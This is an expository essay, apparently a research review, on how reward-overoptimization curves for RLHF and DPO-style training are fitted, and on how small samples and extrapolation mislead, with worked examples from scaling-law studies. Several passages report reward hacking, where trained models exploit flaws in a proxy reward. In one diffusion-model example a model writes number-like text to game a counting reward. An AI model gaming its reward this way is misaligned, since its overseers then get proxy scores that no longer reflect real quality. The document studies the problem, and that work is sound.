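Rafailov and colleagues also fitted the logarithmic form with a different measure of distance, the forward KL divergence. This measure swaps the roles of the two models, so it averages over answers from the starting model and becomes large when the trained model makes those answers unlikely.

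They estimated the forward KL divergence without drawing new answers. For each preferred summary in a held-out part of the dataset, they divided its probability under the starting model by its probability under the trained model, then averaged the logarithms of these ratios. This approximates the forward KL divergence if the starting model writes summaries like the preferred ones, which is plausible after fine-tuning on them. They plotted the square root of the result on the horizontal axis.

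The plots closely resembled the originals, rising and then falling. Rafailov and colleagues used them mainly to examine a puzzling side effect of DPO, which often makes even the preferred answers less likely. The win rate improved at first as this happened, so they concluded that falling likelihoods are not necessarily harmful and may even be needed for improvement.

This second set of fits is a warning about reusing the curve. If one distance is always a fixed multiple of the other, such as twice as large, the logarithmic form still holds because new values of α and β absorb the factor. The form does not carry over when the ratio varies, as it does for these two divergences. Suppose a model starts with two equally likely answers. When training raises the probability of one to 90 percent, the usual KL divergence is 0.37 nats and the forward one is 0.51. At 99 percent, they are 0.64 and 1.61,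 and the ratio of their square roots has grown from 1.2 to 1.6.

If win rate followed the logarithmic form exactly on one axis, it would generally deviate from it on the other. The form seems to fit acceptably on both, although the paper gives no errors for the forward version. We would expect this from a flexible curve that can fit many hump shapes. It is harder to explain if the equation captures something specific about how optimization fails.

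### One run for each setting

The study appeared at NeurIPS, a conference whose papers include a checklist on research practice. Rafailov and colleagues answered no to the item on whether they report error bars or other information about statistical significance. They explain that training is expensive and that they had no budget to run one configuration with several seeds. A seed sets the random choices in a run, such as the order of the training examples, so repeating a run with new seeds shows how much of a result is luck. The researchers used their computing budget to cover many configurations instead, and note that earlier influential papers, including the one by Gao and colleagues, used similar evaluation protocols.

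This was a reasonable use of money for their main question, because a rise and fall that recurs across losses and model sizes is more convincing than a single one measured precisely. The approach is less suited to choosing between two similar curves, because that choice depends on small differences between neighboring points.

With 256 prompts and a win rate near 50 percent, the evaluation alone has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Some of this error cancels when two models answer the same prompts, as they did here. Variation between training runs adds more noise, and one run per setting isn't enough to estimate how much. Rafailov and colleagues repeated DPO three more times in a toy problem with one preference pair, where training takes almost no compute, and found the results noisy. Nobody knows how far that carries over to a 6.9B language model, but it gives no reason to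 assume that the noise is small.

### Other uses of the 2022 curves

Few papers seem to reuse either equation explicitly. Many later papers cite Gao and colleagues for a curve that rises and then falls, and plot their own measurements on similar axes. Even Aouad and colleagues, who revisit the 2022 scaling laws in detail, cite the work on DPO, IPO and SLiC only for its inverted U.

The study most similar to the 2024 fit is by Shi and colleagues, who trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss like SLiC's. They write that they extend the 2022 analysis, but they use neither 2022 equation in their fit. They fit a second-degree polynomial in the average log-likelihood of the preferred answers. Its RMSE was 24 percent lower than a straight line's for the smaller model and 26 percent lower for the larger one. A second-degree polynomial includes every straight line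 as a special case, so its error on the fitted points can never be higher. A reduction of about a quarter suggests that the relationship is curved, but a straight line is an even weaker baseline than a quadratic in KL divergence.

In the table, a dash marks a study that matters here only for the shape it plots.

| Study | Method | Points | Curve | Rival forms | Error measured on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
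| Rafailov and colleagues | DPO, IPO, SLiC | 7 finished models per loss and size, 35 with checkpoints | Logarithmic form in d | Quadratic in KL, quadratic in d | The fitted points |
| Shi and colleagues | DPO, IPO, hinge loss | 6 settings per method, one point every 500 steps | Second-degree polynomial in log-likelihood | Straight line | The fitted points |
| Coste and colleagues | Best-of-n, PPO | Whole curves, averaged over 3 to 5 repeats | Rise and fall | – | – |
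| *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* | DPO | 4 values of λ | Hump | – | – |

Reward-model ensembles are a natural place to look for reuse of the 2022 curves, because they aim to reduce the damage those curves describe. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for example by taking the lowest. Coste and colleagues found that this practically eliminated overoptimization under best-of-n and reduced it under PPO. They compared whole plotted curves and final scores, but fitted neither equation. They repeated their main experiments and showed standard deviations, which the studies with fitted curves lack. To see clear overoptimization under best-of-n, they had to deliberately mislabel a quarter of the training comparisons, because they couldn't run a large enough n to see it otherwise. Without the mislabeling, there was little decline to fit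 a quadratic to.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) likewise ran PPO for 15 epochs against a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and reproduced what it calls the concave-down shape of the gold reward. Both 2022 forms bend downward throughout whenever β is positive, so this shape isn't evidence for one over the other.

Papers on some later preference methods report smaller declines. *AlphaDPO* (2024) evaluated four checkpoints each of SimPO and its own method, which varies the target margin in DPO-like training. Performance fell as the KL divergence grew, but the paper describes the fall as relatively modest. If so, a KL limit taken from another method's curve would stop AlphaDPO training too early.

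The 2022 paper also gives a formula for repeated rounds of training with a fresh reward model in each round. Assuming that α and β stay the same across rounds, it predicts that k rounds covering a total distance d add βd log k to the gold reward. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations with a gold reward model that overoptimization diminishes over successive rounds, and attributes this to the reward models getting closer to the gold standard. This agrees with the direction of the prediction but casts doubt on the assumption that β stays the same, since better reward models had a lower β in the 2022 experiments.

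Research on image generators has adopted the concept of overoptimization more than the method of measuring it. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows examples in pictures. One model, rewarded for showing the right number of animals, learned to write text resembling the number on the image, such as "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. Another, rewarded for images that are hard to compress, eventually produced noise. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) checks for the problem by scoring images with a reward function other than the one used in training. This check can reveal a failure without assuming anything about the shape of a curve.

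*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) is the most cautious. It does not use its exploratory curve fits against KL divergence as quantitative evidence, because how earlier processing produced the horizontal coordinates can't be fully reconstructed. It instead reports a fit of peak performance against model size, with six coefficients and 16 configurations. The paper calls this fit descriptive and warns that its high R² does not establish a universal law, partly because there is no estimate of the variation between seeds.

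## What a handful of points can and cannot decide

Rafailov and colleagues had seven finished models for each combination of loss and model size. With so few points, the fitted coefficients may follow the noise, so that a repeat of the experiment would give different values of α and β. The form of the curve may also be wrong and fit the points by luck. The usual formulas for error bars cover only the noise because they assume the form is correct, so a curve with the wrong shape can still have narrow error bars.

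### Degrees of freedom

Each fitted coefficient lets the curve match some of the noise. Suppose seven measurements have independent noise with standard deviation σ. On average, their squared distances from the true curve add up to 7σ², but their squared distances from a fitted curve with two coefficients add up to only 5σ², because the fitted curve has matched some of the noise. The 5 is the number of degrees of freedom, which is the number of measurements minus the number of fitted coefficients.

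Measuring a curve's error on the points used to fit it makes the fit look better than it is. Even when the form is right, a curve with two coefficients has an RMSE of about 0.85σ on the seven measurements used to fit it and about 1.13σ on fresh measurements at the same distances. Adding an unnecessary third coefficient lowers the error on the fitted measurements to 0.76σ and raises the error on fresh ones to 1.20σ.

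R² overstates the fit for the same reason. If the seven measurements are pure noise, a parabola with an intercept still averages an R² of 0.33, and a cubic averages 0.50. R² also compares the curve only with a flat line at the average. When the gold reward clearly rises and then falls, any smooth curve that rises and falls in roughly the same places will fit much better than that line, whatever its equation.

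### Seven models and two curves

An invented example shows how close the logarithmic and quadratic forms can be. Suppose the true gain in win rate over the starting model follows the logarithmic form d(0.10 − 0.05 log d), and a researcher measures models at d = 1, 2, ..., 7. Without noise, the best-fitting quadratic form would be about d(0.0788 − 0.0112d). The table compares this fit with the true gain, in percentage points. The last column shows a quadratic with an intercept, which a researcher might add when the starting model's win rate is unknown.

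| d | True gain | Quadratic form | Quadratic with intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 13.6 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 12.3 | 13.6 | 12.4 |
| 5 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 10.2 |
| 6 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | −15.1 | −33.2 | −22.1 |

Over the seven measured distances, the quadratic form has an RMSE of 1.7 percentage points and an R² of 0.80. Adding an intercept lowers the RMSE to 0.4 points and raises R² to 0.99, but it is still the wrong equation.

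Now add noise. If the researcher uses 256 prompts per model, as in the 2024 study, each win rate has a standard error of about 3.1 percentage points. (To keep the example simple, assume that this is the only noise, that it is independent from one model to the next, and that the researcher knows the starting model's win rate exactly.)

With this noise, fitting the logarithmic form gives standard errors of 0.014 for α and 0.008 for β, about 15 percent of each coefficient. The errors largely cancel in the ratio α/β, because a fit that overestimates α almost always overestimates β too. The researcher can therefore locate the peak at d = 2.7 with a standard error of only 0.2.

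The quadratic form puts the peak at d = 3.5, also with a standard error of about 0.2. Someone who saw only one of these fits would think the peak was well established, but the two peaks correspond to KL budgets of 7.4 and 12.4 nats. In this case the true curve is flat near its top, so stopping at 3.5 instead of 2.7 lowers the win rate by only about half a percentage point.

The choice of form matters much more beyond the measured range. At d = 10, the logarithmic curve predicts a win rate 15 percentage points below the starting model's, and the quadratic predicts one 33 points below. Noise gives these predictions standard errors of about 6 and 9 points. With four times as many prompts, the standard errors would halve, but the two curves would still be 18 points apart on average.

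### How much data would separate the curves

When the noise level is known, the usual measure of fit is chi-squared, the sum of the squared residuals divided by the squared standard error. The logarithmic form is the true one here, so its expected chi-squared equals its degrees of freedom, 5. The quadratic form's expected chi-squared is 7.2, which would not seem suspicious, because even a correct form gives a value at least that high about one time in five.

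The researcher can also look at the difference between the two values, which averages 2.2 in favor of the true form. Maier (2013), in *Information criteria for deciding between normal regression models*, derives the variance of such a difference. In this example, the standard deviation is 3.0, which is larger than the average, so the wrong form would fit better than the true one in about 23 percent of repetitions.

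Maier reports a common rule of thumb that a difference below 2 is weak evidence and one above 5 is strong. By that rule, this experiment would produce strong evidence for the true form only about one time in six.

The expected difference grows in proportion to the number of prompts. About 1,200 prompts per model would raise it to 10 and cut the chance of preferring the wrong curve to about 5 percent. Measuring at a larger d is more efficient, but it requires training a model well past the peak. Keeping 256 prompts and adding an eighth model at d = 10 would raise the expected difference to 6.1 and cut the chance of preferring the wrong curve to about 11 percent.

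If the quadratic is allowed an intercept, the researcher would need roughly 23,500 prompts per model to reach an expected difference of 10, which makes the task almost impossible. The 2024 paper does not specify whether its quadratic had an intercept, and this matters a good deal for what its comparison of the two forms could show.

These figures are also optimistic, because they leave out the variation between training runs, which more prompts can't reduce.

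### The price of another coefficient

Rival curves often have different numbers of coefficients, and the one with more has an unfair advantage on the fitted points. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrects for this by adding a penalty for each coefficient to a measure of misfit. The researcher then prefers the curve with the lowest total. A version called AICc adds a correction for small samples. For n measurements, k coefficients and a sum of squared residuals S, Maier gives it as

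AICc = n log(S/n) + 2(k + 1)n/(n − k − 2).

The penalty counts k + 1 quantities because the researcher must estimate the noise level as well as the coefficients.

With seven measurements, the penalty is 14 for two coefficients and 28 for three. A third coefficient therefore has to lower 7 log(S/7) by more than 14, which means dividing the squared error by more than e², or about 7.4. A fourth coefficient raises the penalty to 70, so it has to cut the squared error by a further factor of about 400. For five coefficients, the formula divides by zero.

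The penalty in plain AIC is only 2(k + 1), so a third coefficient improves the AIC if it cuts the squared error by just over 25 percent. With seven measurements, that threshold is far too easy to meet. When the true curve has two coefficients and the noise is normally distributed, a useless third coefficient achieves such a cut by luck in about 31 percent of experiments, and the sevenfold cut in fewer than 1 percent.

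The strict threshold also means that AICc will usually reject a third coefficient even when it is useful. In the example with 256 prompts, adding an intercept to the quadratic form cuts the expected squared error from 7.2σ² to 4.1σ². This is a real improvement in shape, but well short of the sevenfold reduction AICc requires. With seven measurements, then, a preference for two coefficients over three reflects the amount of data more than the true curve.

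AICc can't settle the choice between the quadratic and logarithmic forms. Both have two coefficients, so their penalties are equal, and the form with the smaller squared error gets the lower AICc, however small the margin.

Maier also warns that AICc's small-sample correction is meant for data whose noise level is unknown. If the data come with reliable error bars, the right score is chi-squared plus 2k, without the correction, and a third coefficient has to lower chi-squared by only 2. Maier lists astrophysics papers that mistakenly used AICc on data with error bars.

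Win rates fall between these cases. A researcher can calculate the sampling error from the number of prompts, but has to repeat the training runs to estimate the variation between them. Treating the sampling error as the whole error would make the test for an extra coefficient too lenient. AICc is safer here, but its derivation assumes that the candidate form matches the true curve exactly for some choice of coefficients. Maier shows that when this is false and the noise level is unknown, the score can shift by an unknown amount. The logarithmic form is unlikely to be exactly true of any training method because its slope is infinite at the origin.

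### One equation that contains both forms

A researcher doesn't have to treat the two forms as separate candidates. Both belong to the family

R(d) = d(a − b(d^γ − 1)/γ).

When γ is 1, the equation becomes d(a + b − bd), the quadratic form with α = a + b and β = b. As γ approaches 0, (d^γ − 1)/γ approaches log d, and the equation becomes the logarithmic form with α = a and β = b. When γ is between 0 and 1, the curve after the peak falls faster than the logarithmic form and more slowly than the quadratic.

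Apart from the limit at γ = 0, these are the same curves as the power law d(α − βd^γ) that Gao and colleagues tried and dropped in 2022. The new version is easier to fit because a is always the gain at d = 1 and b stays moderate. In the power law, α and β must both become enormous and almost cancel as γ approaches 0, which makes the search for the best values unstable.

With this family, we can test whether a form carries over by estimating one number, γ. Fitting a, b and γ to DPO models should give a γ near 0 if the PPO curve applies to DPO, and near 1 if DPO behaves like best-of-n. A confidence interval containing 0 but not 1 would be evidence for the PPO form over the best-of-n form, and an interval containing both would show that the data are not sufficient to distinguish them.

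With seven models and 256 prompts per model, the 95 percent interval for γ would usually contain both 0 and 1. In the worked example, the standard error of γ is about 0.55, so the interval extends roughly 1.1 on either side of the estimate. With 1,200 prompts per model, the standard error falls to 0.25, which is small enough to separate 0 from 1 in most experiments. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 7,700 prompts per model.

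γ does not have to be 0 or 1. With γ at −0.5, the family fits the seven noiseless values in the example with an RMSE of 1.2 percentage points, better than the quadratic form. At d = 10, it predicts a win rate only 7 points below the starting model's, compared with 15 for the true curve and 33 for the quadratic. Comparing only the two published forms would miss this fit. Estimating γ also shows how uncertain the shape is, whereas picking the better-fitting of two forms hides how little the data may favor it.

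### Several checkpoints from one run

With four checkpoints from each run, Rafailov and colleagues had 35 data points for each loss and model size, but points from the same run are not independent measurements. If all 35 were treated as independent, a third coefficient would be justified under AICc if it cut the squared error by 7 percent, rather than by a factor of seven.

But the five models from one run are not independent. They share λ and the order of training examples, and each model after the first is the previous one trained further. If an unlucky order of examples leaves the model worse than usual at the first checkpoint, it will probably still be worse than usual at the second.

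The loss of information can be severe. If every pair of m measurements has correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If the errors of the five models from one run have a correlation of 0.8, the five are worth about 1.2 independent models, and all 35 are worth about 8. At a correlation of 0.5, the 35 are worth about 12. The correlation is unknown, because estimating it would require repeated runs.

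Researchers can still use checkpoints to measure quite precisely how the win rate changes as a run continues, because an error that raises or lowers a whole run equally cancels out when they compare two checkpoints from that run. Checkpoints are much less useful for predicting what a new run with a different λ or seed would do. A least-squares fit that weights all 35 points equally and treats them as independent does not account for this difference, so its error bars are too narrow.

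Similar problems arise outside machine learning. Altmann (2024), in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, reviews fitted laws for subjects such as city sizes, word frequencies and earthquakes. He attributes the long disputes over their validity mainly to conflicting methods of analysis, models and interpretations, and much less to new findings. One issue he finds recurring is the assumption that observations are independent.

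### The same experiment run by 127 people

Ding (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, measured how much a fitted coefficient changes when different people do the same experiment. The 127 participants came from a graduate machine learning course. Each received three of 18 datasets, which covered subjects such as census records and house prices. They trained standard models, including random forests and linear regression, on seven amounts of data, from 1 to 100 percent of the available training rows.

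Ding then fitted the curve aN^(−b) + c to each of the 1,648 sets of seven test errors, where N is the number of training rows. The exponent b describes how quickly the error falls as N grows, and c is the error that remains however much data there is. Each fit estimated three coefficients from seven points.

Most of the fits looked excellent, with R² above 0.8 for 78 percent of the curves and above 0.9 for 75 percent. R² did reveal some gross failures, such as the fits for lasso, which averaged 0.55. Lasso is a type of linear regression that can shrink all its coefficients to zero when data are scarce, and its error was often flat, which the falling curve could not match.

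The exponents agreed less well than one might expect from the R² values. All participants had instructions to use the same random seed, so identical procedures would have given identical exponents. The exponents were identical in 13 of the 71 combinations of dataset and model type that had at least five participants. The standard deviation of b averaged 14 percent of its mean across all 71. Ding attributes the spread to choices that the instructions left open, such as how to encode categories and fill in missing values. In 10 combinations the standard deviation was at least 30 percent of the mean, which Ding considers more consistent with programming mistakes.

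Because the seed was fixed, the 14 percent doesn't include variation between training runs or data splits. Ding expects that varying the seed would widen the spread. A difference of less than about 15 percent between two research groups' exponents could therefore come entirely from how each group ran its experiments. The figure applies to these models and datasets, and the spread for α or β in a fit to language models could be quite different. But language-model studies also leave many choices open, including the wording of the prompt for the model that judges the answers.

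The seven points behind each curve are not independent, because each smaller training set is contained in the larger ones and all seven errors are measured on the same test set. Ding nested the training sets to reduce the noise between neighboring points. Nesting produces smoother curves, and probably higher R² values, than seven fresh samples would.

The study also shows that R² is a poor guide to whether datasets share a coefficient. Ding fitted all the datasets for each model type together, once with a separate exponent for each dataset and once with a shared exponent. Sharing the exponent lowered R² by at most 0.011. AIC still favored separate exponents for every model type, by margins of 65 to 908, far above Maier's rule-of-thumb threshold of 5 for strong evidence. In simulated data whose exponents were known to differ, sharing an exponent usually lowered R² just as little.

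A poorly determined exponent can also ruin a practical estimate. For a credit dataset of 1,000 rows, a linear model's fitted exponent was 0.038, which implied that the model would need 2.8 billion rows to reach the target error. Ding marks the figure as statistically unreliable.

### Why simpler curves often predict better

Scientists generally prefer a simple curve to a complicated one that fits slightly better, and philosophers have long disagreed about what justifies this. Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, argued that the data can support a choice of form, because a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike makes it possible to estimate from the data how accurately each form will predict. They were rejecting a traditional view that the data can't indicate the form of a curve, so the choice has to rest on prior beliefs, a background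 theory or a taste for simplicity.

Researchers want a curve that fits new data from the same source. The fit to the existing data overstates how well the curve will do this, because the researcher used those data both to choose the coefficients and to judge the result. With seven measurements and two coefficients of a correct form, the expected total squared error is 5σ² on the fitted data and 9σ² on seven fresh measurements at the same distances. The gap is 4σ², or 2σ² for each coefficient. Akaike showed that, at least for large samples, the correction for this gap depends only on the number of coefficients, and AIC adds that correction to the measure of fit on the existing data.

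On this view, simplicity is valuable because extra coefficients fit noise. A simple form can predict better than a complicated one that includes the true curve. In the worked example, the true curve belongs to the family with γ and is not quadratic. With fewer than about 118 prompts per model, the quadratic would still predict fresh measurements at the same seven distances slightly better on average, because estimating γ from such noisy data would add more error than using the wrong shape.

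The argument concerns new data from the same process, so it does not support reusing the curve for a different training method. The calculation above also keeps the distances the same, and the quadratic that predicts well between d = 1 and d = 7 is still badly wrong at d = 10. *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians*, a defense of Bayesian methods against Forster's criticisms, argues that AIC does worse on small samples than minimum message length. That method prefers the hypothesis that allows the shortest combined description of itself and the data, so a coefficient adds more length when it has to be stated more precisely.

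Forster and Sober themselves raised another problem with AIC. Suppose a researcher fits a cubic with four coefficients, then presents that exact curve as a theory with no adjustable coefficients. It fits as well as any cubic can and receives no penalty, so it gets the best score. The score is misleading because AIC counts only the coefficients that remain free, not the ones the researcher has already fixed using the data.

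Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, argue that the method is reliable only when the researcher has a reason, independent of the current data, for considering each candidate. They simulated 10 million datasets of 100 points each. When they built the fixed curve from each dataset's own best cubic, the score overstated its predictive accuracy by an average of 4.0 units of log-likelihood, one for each hidden coefficient. For a curve chosen in advance that happened to lie close to the best cubic, the score was too high by only 0.43, so the curve's good fit was mostly real evidence.

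Trying many candidate forms causes a similar bias, even if the researcher tailors none of them to the data. Each form's score depends partly on luck, and the more forms are compared, the luckier the winner is likely to be. Fatollahi and Alishahi therefore reject the argument that bad candidates will score badly, so adding them is harmless.

By this requirement, the logarithmic form's good fit to the DPO, IPO and SLiC results in 2024 is better evidence than its fit to the PPO curves, because Gao and colleagues used the PPO curves to choose the form and the 2024 results had no influence on that choice. But the quadratic form fitted the 2024 results about as well, so the same applies to it.

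## How predictions fail outside the measured range

Predictions beyond the measured range fail for three main reasons. The curve may have the right functional form, but the data may be too sparse or noisy to determine its coefficients. The form may be wrong but close to the truth within the measured range. Or the model may start to do something new beyond that range, such as exploiting a flaw in the reward model that it had not found before. More measurements in the same range make the coefficients more certain and can expose a wrong form, but they can't reveal a change that begins only outside it.

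Much of the evidence comes from scaling laws, fitted curves that predict a language model's loss from its size, the amount of training data or the computing power used to train it. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text. Researchers fit these laws to dozens or hundreds of training runs and have sometimes trained much larger models afterwards, so they have more experience extrapolating scaling laws than reward curves.

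### Near-optimal fits

Fitting software returns a single curve, but many other sets of coefficients may match the data almost as well. Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how much the predictions of these near-optimal fits can differ in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026). They generated ten artificial losses, with 2 percent noise, at training budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 floating-point operations (FLOP), and fitted the form L = E + A/C^p, where C is the compute and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Two of the fits had errors within 1 percent of the lowest possible. At 300 times the largest budget, the compute they implied for reaching the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

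Factors this large are possible partly because loss falls slowly as compute grows. With an exponent p of 0.18, for example, lowering the part of the loss above E by 10 percent takes about 1.8 times as much compute.

Mlodozeniec and Frei designed the artificial data to be ambiguous, so the factor of 74.6 shows what can happen but not what is typical. They also examined four published datasets of 81 to 149 training runs, using the form L = E + A/N^p + B/T^q, where N is the number of parameters and T is the number of training tokens (pieces of text). *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) introduced this form, called the Chinchilla law after the model that tested it. For each dataset, Mlodozeniec and Frei searched for curves that fit at least as well as the one from the standard fitting procedure. At 300 times the largest budget, the most extreme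 of these curves differed in compute by factors of 14 to 146.

Part of that spread comes from poor optimization. The standard procedure searches from many starting points and keeps the best result, but that result's fitting error was 2 to 180 percent above the minimum. Some rival curves may therefore have qualified only because the required fit was easy to achieve. The search for extreme curves could also have missed some, in which case the true ranges are wider. Each measurement came from one training run, and the ranges don't include variation between seeds.

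### How to bound the predictions

Mlodozeniec and Frei use the branch-and-bound method to find the full range of predictions among near-optimal fits. They first rewrite the law so that raising any coefficient raises the predicted loss at every measured point. The three-coefficient form becomes L = E + Hr^s, where H is the second term's value at the smallest budget, r is e^(−p), and s is the logarithm of the ratio of the budget to the smallest budget.

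The method then works with boxes, meaning ranges for all the coefficients at once. Suppose a box has E between 1.0 and 1.2, H between 2.0 and 2.5, and r between 0.7 and 0.8. At s = 1, every curve in the box predicts a loss between 1.0 + 2.0 × 0.7 = 2.4 and 1.2 + 2.5 × 0.8 = 3.2. If the measured loss is 3.5, all of them miss by at least 0.3. Adding up such unavoidable errors over the data gives a lower bound on the fitting error anywhere in the box. (The actual method compares logarithms of losses, but the reasoning is the same.)

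If the lower bound exceeds the allowed error, the program discards the box without testing any curve inside it. To find the highest prediction at some larger budget, it repeatedly takes the remaining box that allows the highest prediction there. If every curve in that box fits well enough, the search ends. Otherwise, the program splits the box in two and continues. A mirrored search finds the lowest prediction. With three coefficients, each search took under a minute. With five, the searches at the required precision exceeded the researchers' computing budget, so the ranges of 14 to 146 come from an ordinary search and have no guarantee.

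The two reward curves from 2022 do not need this search if the researcher fits them by least squares. Their predictions are linear in α and β, so a formula gives the range. The tolerance must still be chosen carefully, because 1 percent is not a confidence level. With seven measurements and two coefficients, moving a prediction by one standard error typically raises the squared error by about 20 percent, so a range that includes only fits with squared error within 1 percent of the lowest would be much too narrow.

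Even a guaranteed range covers only curves of the chosen form. In the artificial example, the near-optimal fits predict losses between 0.120 and 0.239 at the distant budget, but the true loss there is 0.045, far below the guaranteed range. The fits miss it because the data came from a power law whose exponent changes partway through the measured range, and the chosen form fits the change of exponent as the start of a plateau.

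### An interval fifty times too narrow

A mistake in the fitting can also make error bars wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the Chinchilla law to 240 data points reconstructed from the positions and colors of dots in a published figure. They examined q/(p + q), which determines how quickly the best model size grows with compute. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported an 80 percent interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for it.

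Besiroglu and colleagues estimated 0.513, with an interval about 0.05 wide, 50 times wider than the original study's interval. Because errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, matching the original precision would take 2,500 times as many runs. They estimated that this would require about 600,000 training runs, while the original study probably had fewer than 500.

One of the original study's lead authors later explained that the problem came from the fitting program, which averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them. This changed the scale of the errors and made the optimizer stop too early. The researchers had repeated the fit on resampled data to estimate the uncertainty, but each time the optimizer stopped early and barely moved from its starting values. The repeated fits therefore agreed closely, which made the estimates look more precise than they were.

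The faulty coefficients implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter at the scale of the Chinchilla model. The refit implies about 20, which is the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used to train the model and the one their two other methods recommended. The study's main conclusion held because those two methods supported it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the analysis under various perturbations and also found its guidance robust.

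Separately, the paper printed q as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, and this rounding raises the predicted data term by about 13 percent at 10^11 tokens. Anyone who reuses published coefficients far from the original data should get them unrounded.

### Two laws that agree only where people measured

The Chinchilla law replaced an earlier one by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Their law for compute was a pure power law, with loss proportional to C^(−0.050) when compute is used optimally. It has no constant E, so the predicted loss approaches zero as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that performance must eventually flatten out, but they saw no sign of this in trends spanning more than six orders of magnitude.

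The table shows how a pure power law could look right. The second column gives the loss at each budget, assuming that the refitted Chinchilla law is true and that the model is the best size for that budget. The third column extends a pure power law fitted to the logarithms of the first four losses.

| Compute (FLOP) | Chinchilla law | Pure power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.49 | 3.43 |
| 10^19 | 2.93 | 2.98 |
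| 10^20 | 2.55 | 2.60 |
| 10^21 | 2.31 | 2.26 |
| 10^22 | 2.14 | 1.97 |
| 10^23 | 2.03 | 1.72 |
| 10^24 | 1.96 | 1.50 |

Over the fitted range, the power law is never off by more than 2 percent, and its R² on the logarithms is 0.99. Its exponent is 0.060, close to the published one. But at about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 40 times beyond the fitted range, it predicts a loss below 1.82, which no amount of compute can reach under the Chinchilla law. The only warning inside the range is that the power law is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, a pattern that 2 percent noise could easily hide.

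The two studies also differed on how to use additional compute. For a tenfold increase, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times as much data, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. The best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73 in the first study and as C^0.50 in the second. If the two relationships gave the same best size at one budget, they would differ by a factor of 4.9 at a budget 1,000 times larger.

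Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found that most of the disagreement arose because the earlier study did not count embedding parameters, which convert tokens into vectors. These are a negligible part of a large model but a substantial part of a small one, and the earlier study used models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. Pearce and Song generated artificial data from the Chinchilla law over these sizes, left out the embedding parameters, and fitted a power law. They obtained exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. When parameters are counted this way, the true relation is a curve that bends rather than a power law, and the earlier exponent was a reasonable local description of it.

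Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recommendation by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. This is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its compute budget, but it doesn't establish the exact form of the new law, since any law that recommended a much smaller model would have passed the same test. The researchers also saw slight curvature in their data, so the exponent of 0.50 may also hold only over a limited range.

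Other comparisons show that a curve of the wrong form can still have a high R². *Skaling* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla law and a new law to a set of training runs called Farseer, with R² values of 0.995 and 0.998 respectively, but the Chinchilla law's error on larger models was about three times the new law's. On a restricted set of runs, a variant of the new law had a slightly higher R² than the new law itself (0.996 against 0.995), but its error on the models furthest from the fitted runs was nearly four times as large.

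*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports a similar failure of error bars. It fits laws to models that all have the same ratio of tokens to parameters, then predicts models with other ratios. The 2020 law for size and data had a typical error of 0.366, over seven times the standard deviation of 0.049 calculated from the fit. For the Chinchilla law, the error was 0.242, five times the calculated 0.048. Some of the 2020 law's error came from an optimizer that got stuck, but the calculated uncertainty did not reflect any of the error. Rafailov and colleagues' finished DPO, IPO and SLiC models have a similar limitation, because only λ varied within each combination of loss and model size.

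### When task performance follows a smooth curve

Developers care more about how well a model does on tasks such as answering questions than about its loss, so researchers also fit curves that predict task performance from loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study of such curves. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly after a flat stretch.

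These counts come from one study's models and tasks and could differ elsewhere, but they make it hard to assume that a smooth curve will fit a task nobody has checked. Sudden jumps are the worst case for extrapolation, because measurements on the flat stretch before a jump contain almost no information about where it will come or how large it will be.

A trend can also be missing because the models' losses span too narrow a range. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models showed no trend because their losses were too similar. Another group's models covered a wider range of losses and showed a clearer trend.

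### Rewards that grow without limit

The formula that Gao and colleagues derived for repeated rounds of training, each with a fresh reward model, takes a curve measured in one situation and applies it to another. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, the logarithmic form gives a gain of (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) per round. Multiplying by k gives the total,

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

This is the logarithmic form with α replaced by α + β log k, so its peak is at d = k exp(α/β − 1) and has a height of kβ exp(α/β − 1). That height is k times the peak for a single round, so it grows without limit as k increases.

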